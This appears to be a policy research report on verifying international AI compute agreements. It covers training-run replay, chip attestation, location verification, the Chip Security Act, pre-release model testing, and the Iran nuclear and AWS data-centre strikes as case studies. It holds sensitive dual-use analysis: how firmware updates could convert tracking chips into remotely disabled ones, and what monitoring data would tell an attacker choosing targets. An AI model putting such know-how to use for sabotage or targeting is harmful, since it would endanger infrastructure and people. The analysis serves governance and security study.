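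*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a check on one block of training, meaning a few layers of the model over a few steps. A sealed-off part of a processor loads the saved numbers and confirms that their fingerprints match the record. It then recalculates the block's output, and the check fails if the result differs from the recorded output by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Similar checks follow for the adjustments to the model.

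Sampling keeps the cost down. If 1 per cent of the recorded segments are false, checking 300 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Once the verifier trusts the records, it subtracts the declared work from the chip-hours available and checks whether enough remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

The hard part is finding a place to repeat the computing, because the owner will not send its model to a rival's computers and the rival will not trust the owner's. Both MIRI and the Oxford Martin report therefore propose a data centre that the two sides secure together, where each can run tests on the other's data and see only the results. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". If the example run had 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them would take 3 per cent of the original computing, or about 3,000 chips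 working for 90 days. The site would also hold parts of both countries' most valuable models, so it would be an obvious target for spies.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this kind of replay as still needing research and development.

### Statements from the chip

A chip can also use a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about its own state or activity, such as which program it is running. This is called attestation. Some leading AI chips already have a related feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without either seeing the other's data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think that chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

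Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced government. The draft treaty repeats an estimate that developing versions with strong security would take two to five years, and new chips would then have to replace old ones. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so neither China nor the United States could confirm that a chip designed in the other country did only what its designer promised.

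A compromise is to attach a separate, simpler processor to the chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and could then be added to existing chips.

Some of these features would control hardware as well as monitor it. The draft treaty allows for "remote deactivation capabilities" that its governing council could use if it could not verify compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals that would require every party to sign its approval electronically before a large training run could start. Such controls could stop a forbidden run without a bombing, but they would also turn the monitoring equipment into a weapon, as the Hellfire missile did to the Predator drone.

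Baker, Kulp and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement. In the draft treaty, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. Either member could therefore block the use of the switch against itself, but a country outside the council could not.

### Limits on research

Counting operations becomes less useful as training methods improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in five years. A finished model can also perform better if it does more computing before it answers, and a limit on training does not cover that computing.

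MIRI therefore also proposes banning some research, though such a ban is much harder to verify. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small.

Verification would then have to focus on people. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, including auditors stationed inside companies, interviews, searches, whistleblower rewards, monitoring software on researchers' computers and AI programs that review code. Several could begin soon because governments already use them in other fields. Others, such as the AI reviewers, need more work. A reviewer might report only whether it had found a violation, but inspectors would need to know that it had seen all the code and judged it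 correctly.

Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers are relevant, which may be a manageable number. But AI systems already do a growing share of the research, and they are easier to copy and harder to find than people.

### What each mechanism gives an attacker

| Mechanism | What an enemy could learn | How it could use this | Could it learn this without an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
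| Satellite images and power estimates | Location and rough size of large sites; their substations, power lines and cooling | Choosing which site to hit, and where | Yes, mostly |
| Chip registers and inspections | Exact numbers and types of chips, including at smaller sites; building layouts and security routines | Ranking sites, knowing that the list is complete, planning sabotage | Partly |
| Power meters and network devices on site | When large runs start and stop; how hard the chips are working; bottlenecks | Timing an attack to do the most damage | Only with spies or hacking |
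| Re-running declared work | Pass or fail if security holds; code, data and parts of the model if it does not | Copying a model or looking for its weaknesses | Only with spies or hacking |
| Chip attestation | Which chips are working, what software they run and how often they fail | Judging spare capacity; disabling chips, if the system includes an off switch | Only with spies or hacking |
| Limits on research | Names, skills and current work of leading researchers | Recruiting, threatening or killing key people | Partly, from publications and job records |

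The methods that governments could use soonest would also help most with an air strike. Registers and inspections work with present technology, and they reveal where computing hardware is and how much of it there is. Re-running and attestation need years of development and mainly put industrial secrets at risk, which would matter more to companies than to a military choosing targets.

A strike is a realistic concern. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. But the agreement would do little to further expose the largest sites, because satellites can already find them and companies often announce them. It would do more to expose smaller sites and any government computing that a rival had not identified.

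### Four designs compared

Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report relies most on access. Most of the technical methods it reviews need years of work, so it proposes physical inspections in the meantime. Inspections are practical, but they replace a technical problem with the one Coe and Vaynman described, in which inspectors see more than the host can safely show.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Once fully developed, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so the failure of one would not ruin the agreement. Their proposal focuses on work that uses thousands of chips for several months and leaves smaller users alone, which also limits what a monitor learns. However, each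 added layer is another way for information to leak, and because one layer is national intelligence, some of the verification would openly be spying.

The Oxford Martin report mostly covers ways to hide the content of the work. Fingerprints would come from the chips, the network or both, and the jointly secured data centre would test the data behind them. Harack and colleagues think that, with a serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres this way within a few years. They also advise against putting AI chips next to sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors have no reason to go near it. For armed forces that will not reveal where their computers are, they suggest studying data centres in shipping containers, which the owner could move to secret locations while monitoring continued.

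MIRI's draft treaty would do nearly the opposite by gathering chips into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, but small clusters would have to move into monitored buildings. The treaty's technical body could also tell a country to use fewer sites. Inspectors would then have fewer places to inspect. The draft also gives a military reason: "Consolidated assets are easier to surveil and disable if necessary."

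Under the draft, members could respond with cyberattacks, seizures or "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware" if there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, these would be a last resort after measures such as sanctions. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft cites Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, as one precedent.

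The same treaty would authorise both monitoring and attack, so this would not be a case of one drifting into the other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that the threat has to be explicit to deter cheating, and that spelling out the conditions makes abuse less likely. They accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider an uncontrolled race to superintelligence much more dangerous.

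Centralisation would still change an attacker's calculation. Small nuclear arsenals are protected partly by the attacker's doubt about whether it has found everything. A complete register, checked by inspectors, would remove that doubt for AI computing power, and putting more chips in each building would leave fewer targets. The United States and China could threaten nuclear retaliation, but most other members could not.

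The draft's rules on information make this worse. Inspectors would have to protect secrets and report only what was relevant, but the technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China to help their intelligence agencies check compliance. After the spying in Iraq, the Amorim panel recommended that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors. The two governments would probably insist on seeing the data themselves before trusting such a treaty. Other countries would then have to give two foreign intelligence services a full account of their computing.

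### Secrecy, doubt and demands for access

Daley thinks the trade-off between transparency and security could get worse even if monitoring technology improves. A country that fears spying restricts the data it provides. Its rival then becomes less sure that the country is complying, and politicians who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

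AI could speed up the cycle because, as Vaynman also warned, software can extract valuable information from details that look harmless. A series of reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and records of failed chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the reports for future systems to analyse, so the inspected country may share less.

The political part of the argument draws on the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a technical calculation. The talks failed to ban underground tests. Governments would face similar arguments about how large a secret training run a monitor must be able to detect, and how quickly.

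Iraq in the 1990s fits this pattern quite well. It hid things from inspectors, the inspectors began listening to its security forces, and this gave Iraq a better reason to hide things. But the cycle is not inevitable. In the INF talks, the United States dropped its demand that inspectors be allowed to go anywhere once it considered admitting Soviet inspectors on the same terms. A government that has to accept the same checks it demands has a reason to ask for fewer. This would restrain the United States and China in dealing with each other more than in dealing with a country that has no inspectors to send.

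Harack and colleagues propose a technical way to end the cycle. If a computer could prove that it had followed the rules while revealing nothing else, a country could satisfy its rival without exposing its secrets. One tool for this is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Harack and colleagues do not expect any real system to be perfect, but they think governments could come close.

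Daley agrees that such methods can help. He calls the goal "filterability", which means the inspected country can separate the answer about compliance from other information and check what the monitor collected. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, which is far from verifying a treaty between rival states. A proof also cannot determine how much risk a government should accept or who decides when the evidence is unclear. He thinks better design would slow the cycle but not stop it.

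The technical methods are most useful for protecting the contents of a training run. They could remove much of the fear of industrial spying, and a government with less to hide from inspectors would have less reason to restrict them. They do much less to stop a rival from using the monitoring to choose targets. A mathematical proof can show what a known group of chips did, but not that a country has no other chips. To check that, the monitor needs registers, inspections, satellites and informants, which also reveal where the chips are. The movable data centres in the Oxford Martin report are meant to avoid this problem, but a rival would still have to believe that it knew how many containers there were.

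## National monitoring of AI chips and models, 2025–2026

The United States has started monitoring AI chips and models on its own authority, without an international treaty for checking how rivals use chips. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it now wants to know where the chips it allows abroad end up. It also seeks access to American companies' best models before release. This kind of monitoring is quicker to set up than a treaty because rivals do not have to consent, but it also means they have not negotiated limits on what the US government may do with the information.

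Smuggling is the main reason for tracking chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Such estimates are very uncertain, because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes investigators have caught. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

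### Timing a signal

Location verification means checking where an AI chip physically is. Satellite navigation is poorly suited to this. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls, and that a chip's owner could fake them.

The favoured alternative is to time a message. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time. Nothing travels faster than light, so a short delay proves that the chip is close. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has 5 milliseconds to travel each way, and the greatest possible distance is:

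300,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,500 km

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the limit falls to about 1,000 kilometres if the signal stays in fibre. A verifier who suspects cheating should use the larger limit, because a radio link can carry a signal faster than fibre. Cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays, so when no one is cheating, the chip is usually much closer than either limit.

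This is precise enough to check which side of some borders a chip is on. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away. But a slow reply could come from a chip in China or from one on a busy network in Malaysia, and an owner can always delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its key. Another device near the landmark could then answer for a chip in China. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware rather than by its key, which worked in small tests.

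### What an attacker could learn

Timed signals locate a chip far too coarsely for aiming a weapon. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, which is not enough to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A circle with that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, three times the largest area that the nuclear test-ban treaty lets inspectors search. To locate a chip to within 100 metres this way, the verifier would have to time the signal's round trip to within a millionth of a second and know the cable's length almost exactly.

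Timed signals are also a poor way to find chips whose owners want to hide them. An army using smuggled chips could disconnect them from outside networks.

The records behind the signals would be more useful to an attacker than the signals themselves. Somebody can only notice that a chip has moved if they know where it is supposed to be. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends that a single body be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after resale. That body could be the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If its records included delivery addresses, they would be accurate to the building, and the signals would only confirm that each entry was still roughly right. Anyone who obtained the records could see how many chips each customer had. Like a treaty's chip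 register, the records would mainly expose smaller sites.

American intelligence agencies already contribute to this work. Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS looks for smuggling partly with "all-source intelligence". In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology asked whether the intelligence agencies were now best placed to support chip controls that depend on timely, detailed information. In that role, the agencies would probably see the location records too, and information would flow in both directions. In Iraq, the UN's inspectors lost control of what happened to the recordings after the eavesdropping passed to the National Security Agency (NSA).

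### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the revised bill. The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism", up from 180 days in the original. Either timed signals or periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify. Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, or when there were signs of tampering. The department could later require stronger mechanisms. It would also be allowed, but not required, to record the location and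 user of every exported advanced chip.

Rehman, who supports a pause in AI development, wants that record to be compulsory because it could later help verify an AI treaty. This is probably right, but officials could give a list made for catching smugglers to military planners as easily as to treaty inspectors, without altering it.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a more cautious report that Scott had "signaled his support". Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but its leaders had not yet released the final text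 of this one. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures, said exported chips should carry a tag "so we can tell what country it goes to", and timed signals can often show which country a chip is in.

### Whether tracking would work

CSET supports location verification, with qualifications. Its researchers compared five kinds of check: inspector visits, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and electronic methods of locating a chip. They judged only timed signals and inspector visits to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The researchers still recommend sending inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

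CSET expects timed signals to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings. For example, the signals cannot show who is using a chip, so they would not detect a Chinese company renting one legally installed in Malaysia. They also reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.

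In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster admitted that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

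Nvidia's own actions are better evidence that tracking is feasible. On 30 November it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and can verify their location for American export checks. However, Voltgrid News reports that the signed statements Fleet Intelligence relies on work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, so older ones would need other checks. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive the data outside audits.

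Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, but periodic audits would satisfy the March version of the bill. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law raises a more serious concern that the tracking mechanisms could create new weaknesses for hackers to exploit. China had raised a similar concern the year before.

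### The H20 dispute

In the summer of 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. It demanded documents about the alleged "backdoor", a hidden way into the chip, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

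In the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips contain any of these. He argued that a built-in off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". His main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA promoted in 1993. The chip let the government read the messages it encrypted, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Reber's assurances may have been less convincing to Beijing because he had once been a cybersecurity official in the US government, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) points out.

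The Chinese accusation seems to have rested on American proposals more than on anything found in an H20. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Foster wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He said Nvidia's chips already contained much of the tracking technology. A year earlier, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. Beijing also had a commercial motive, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

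Nvidia's denial that its chips contain a secret off switch is probably true, since the discovery of one would badly damage its foreign sales. But a customer cannot fully confirm this without destroying the chip.

About a week after the blog post, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Crouse (2025) writes in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* that the trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside servers made by Dell and Super Micro. This did not contradict Nvidia, which had spoken only about its own chips, but that distinction would have done little to reassure a Chinese buyer. The trackers resemble the antennas reportedly hidden in Iraq's camera relays, although the trackers were meant to enforce export law.

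### From reporting to disabling

A chip that only reports its location keeps computing whether or not anyone answers its messages. Disabling a chip remotely requires an extra control, which either stops the chip when it receives a signed order or prevents it from running without a valid licence. The issuer of a licence can stop the chip without sending an order by letting the licence expire. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced AI chips.

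A firmware update can turn a chip that reports its location into one that can be disabled remotely. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Manufacturers issue new versions to fix faults, and modern chips generally accept only versions the manufacturer has signed. A chip with location verification already holds a secret identifier and regularly contacts an outside server. The manufacturer, perhaps on a government's orders, could sign new firmware that stops the chip when the server's reply is missing or unfavourable, and the owner might install it as a routine update.

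The same hardware can sometimes both monitor AI chips and control them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes hardware that could check how the chips in a cluster are connected and, if regulators authorised it, limit how many could connect. Switching from monitoring to control would not require changes to the hardware, whereas engineers had to strengthen the Predator's wings and modify a missile to arm it.

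An owner who expects an attack can refuse updates, test them first on a few chips or cut the chips off from outside networks. Cutting them off would not work if the chips needed a regularly renewed licence, because an isolated chip would eventually stop working. Requiring licences would therefore be a much bigger step towards a weapon than requiring chips to report their location. It would also be dangerous for the United States, which depends heavily on the same chips, because an enemy who stole the signing key could use it against American data centres.

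*The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill of the same name, says the bill "explicitly forbids" off switches. The clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). On that wording, a manufacturer could still add an off switch voluntarily, and a later law could require one.

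Reber's 2025 blog post made a different distinction, between a hardwired off switch and "optional software features, controlled by the user". Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool in December 2025. Less than a year later, it said it would require the tool for some customers. The change shows how quickly a company under political pressure can make an optional feature compulsory. It is not a conversion from monitoring system to weapon, because Nvidia has published the code and nothing suggests that the software can disable a chip.

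### Testing models before release

Monitoring models can give a government offensive knowledge more directly than tracking chips can. In August 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

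Suppose government testers want to know whether a model can break into computer systems. They could give it an old program with a flaw that engineers have already repaired. If the model finds the flaw, the testers learn about the model's ability without learning a new way to attack anyone. But the model may have read about the flaw during training, so the testers may also want to try programs that people still use. If it breaks into one of those, the testers have a working attack that the program's maker does not know about.

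The testers can report the flaw to the maker, and the attack will lose most of its value as users install the fix. Alternatively, the government can keep the flaw secret and exploit it. It could also use its early access to have the model search for more flaws. In this report's terms, exploiting a test result would be reusing the data, and searching for new targets under cover of a safety test would be misusing the access. A working method of breaking into a computer is already most of a weapon, unlike a satellite photograph of a silo, which is useless for attack without a missile.

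Outsiders cannot tell whether the government has done either. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials were still withholding details of the framework in early November.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about weaknesses in cryptography that they had found through their own research, not through a government test. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked them to pause such research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. The NSA helps protect American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so the agency could use the same discovery for both.

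The known response was defensive. American officials urged a faster switch to newer encryption, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This does not show that the NSA has used the findings for attack, though any such use would almost certainly be secret. Saving the weaknesses for attack would also be risky. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a weakness that the NSA saved to use against others could soon be used against Americans.

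## Attacks on inspected sites and data centres, 2025–2026

No country has yet put its AI data centres under international inspection, so nobody knows whether inspection would make them easier to attack. The nearest comparison is Iran's nuclear programme, which the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, was inspecting when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. Iran says the agency helped the attackers. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres that nobody had declared to any inspector.

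### Which sites the attackers hit

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities under an agreement that lets inspectors check whether nuclear material is going into weapons. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, a June 2026 report to its governing board, lists them by name and town. Israel attacked several of them between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three on 22 June. Both countries attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026. The table shows the damage the IAEA had recorded by June 2026.

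| Place | Main facilities | June 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Two uranium enrichment plants | Both hit | Damage to the entrance buildings of one |
| Fordow | An enrichment plant inside a mountain | Hit | None recorded |
| Isfahan | Four plants that process uranium or make fuel, and a new enrichment plant | All four hit; Iran says the new plant was too | None recorded |
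| Khondab | A reactor under construction and a heavy-water plant (which does not count as a nuclear facility) | Both hit | Severe damage to the heavy-water plant |
| Bushehr | A working power reactor and two other units | Not hit | Damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor |

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began first. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers targeted, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

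### What the inspectors lost

The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and withdrew its staff from Iran. In early July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board asked for reports on the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium.

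In February 2026 Iran defended its refusal by telling the agency that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". In August, the head of its atomic energy organisation said inspectors could not visit the bombed sites without an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that by mid-November the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at Bushehr.

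The IAEA's biggest worry is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The IAEA says its inspectors last verified this material a few days before the first attack. They should normally do so every month (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026), so by November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks. Murphy's *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (2026) reports that much of the uranium probably survived the bombing.

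Commercial satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

Some of the gaps in the agency's knowledge predate the attacks. Iran shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so they could no longer count the machines it uses to enrich uranium. But they still had partial knowledge of the enriched uranium itself, and they lost almost all of it because of the bombing.

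### Whether inspectors leaked

Iran claims that the IAEA passed secrets to its enemies and that the agency's official reports helped them. Even if both claims are true, the attackers may also have had good intelligence of their own.

Before the bombing, Iranian news agencies carried accusations that the IAEA had leaked information to Israel. On 10 June 2025 Fars quoted an intelligence source who said the IAEA had secretly given Israel confidential Iranian letters, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. The IAEA had also allegedly disclosed the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Two days later Tasnim, a news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards, published documents that it called evidence of "full cooperation" between Grossi and Israel.

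Even if the documents Tasnim released are real, they do not show anyone passing on inspection secrets. Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025) describes an apparent letter from 2016, before Grossi led the IAEA, in which Israel's ambassador to the agency asked him for a meeting. Other documents were emails about academic panel discussions. Amir Rashidi, a digital security specialist at an Iranian human rights group, doubted that the documents were authentic, partly because Tasnim had released only screenshots and the pages had Persian-Arabic numbering.

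Grossi has called the accusation "lies" and said the bombed sites were already well known to the public, according to The Jerusalem Post. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reported that Iran's atomic chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated the accusation in November 2026, saying Grossi had "become one of our enemies" and was relaying information to them.

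There is no good public evidence of a leak. But Grossi cannot vouch for everything his inspectors do, and in Iraq the leaders of the UN commission apparently did not know about the antennas hidden in their own equipment. Iran has another reason to worry about individuals. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran has cited a reward the US offered for nuclear information, which might tempt an inspector as well as an Iranian engineer.

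### Whether the agency's reports helped

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. *UN nuclear chief Grossi denies Iranian blame for war* (Stickings, 2025) quotes an Iranian spokesman as saying that Israel had used the allegations made at the agency as a "final pretext" for war. Grossi replied that it was "absolutely absurd" to call an IAEA report a green light for an attack.

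Israel could not have prepared such a large operation in a day, so the board's decision did not prompt it. The decision may have made the attack easier to defend in public. If so, the report was politically useful to the attackers, which is a different complaint from saying that it helped them target the sites.

The reports could also have helped with targeting without being leaked, because the IAEA sends them to its board and to the UN Security Council, and the United States sits on both. The June 2026 report, which the agency later made public, identifies the Isfahan tunnels as a place where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 60 per cent. An attacker could find the tunnel entrances in satellite images, but would have more trouble working out what was behind them. It is not publicly known whether American or Israeli planners learned anything from the reports.

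### What the attackers knew already

The evidence for independent intelligence is much stronger, though most of it comes from the attackers. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's (DTRA) *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025) gives Caine's account of how the United States planned its attack on Fordow. In 2009 intelligence officials showed a DTRA officer pictures of construction in an Iranian mountain. He and a colleague spent more than 15 years studying the site, including its geology, ventilation and electrical systems. When they realised no American bomb could destroy it, they worked with industry on one that might.

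The planners chose two ventilation shafts as the way in and assigned six bombs to each. In the days before the attack, Iran covered the shafts with concrete. Caine said the Americans knew the dimensions of the covers and allowed for them, using the first bomb to remove the cover, the next four to go down the shaft, and the sixth as a spare.

Caine had an obvious reason to praise his own side's work, and some of what the officers knew may have come from inspectors' reports. The concrete covers are harder to explain that way. The IAEA reports quarterly, which is too slow to describe something built a few days earlier, and it had stopped inspecting nine days before the American attack. (DTRA also carries out American arms control inspections, although nothing suggests that its inspectors helped to plan this attack.)

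Israel also says it found a site that Iran had not declared. In March 2026 its army said it had tracked nuclear scientists to an underground compound near Tehran and bombed it, according to AFP's *Israel army says struck ‘covert underground’ nuclear site in Iran* (2026). The army's claim that the scientists were developing part of a nuclear weapon there is unconfirmed. The compound is not on the IAEA's list, so if the army's account is right, Israel found it without a declaration.

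The attackers could probably have carried out both campaigns without any help from inspectors. Admitting inspectors still put Iran at a disadvantage, because their reports gave governments that were considering an attack a record of what its programme contained. Inspection also did not protect Iran from attack, and other countries are likely to remember that when asked to declare their data centres.

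### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the day after the new war began, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. A nearby drone strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

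AWS divides each region into "availability zones", each with its own power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at once. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports disruption at several large banks, two payment companies and a ride-hailing service.

In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage to several zones. Another drone had reportedly hit an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, adding to the damage from the March strikes.

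### What Iran was aiming at

Fars said Iran had attacked the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026) notes in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Amazon would not comment on the claim. Taken literally, the statement means that Iran attacked the site partly to learn what it was used for, by seeing what stopped working.

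*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites it struck did any American or Israeli military work. Cloud companies do not publish customer lists or say where they run each customer's programs, and they can move work between sites. According to an article republished by Georgia Tech, American rules generally require companies to keep military data in the United States or on American bases. A US Air Force contractor thought the strikes might still have affected some contractors' data.

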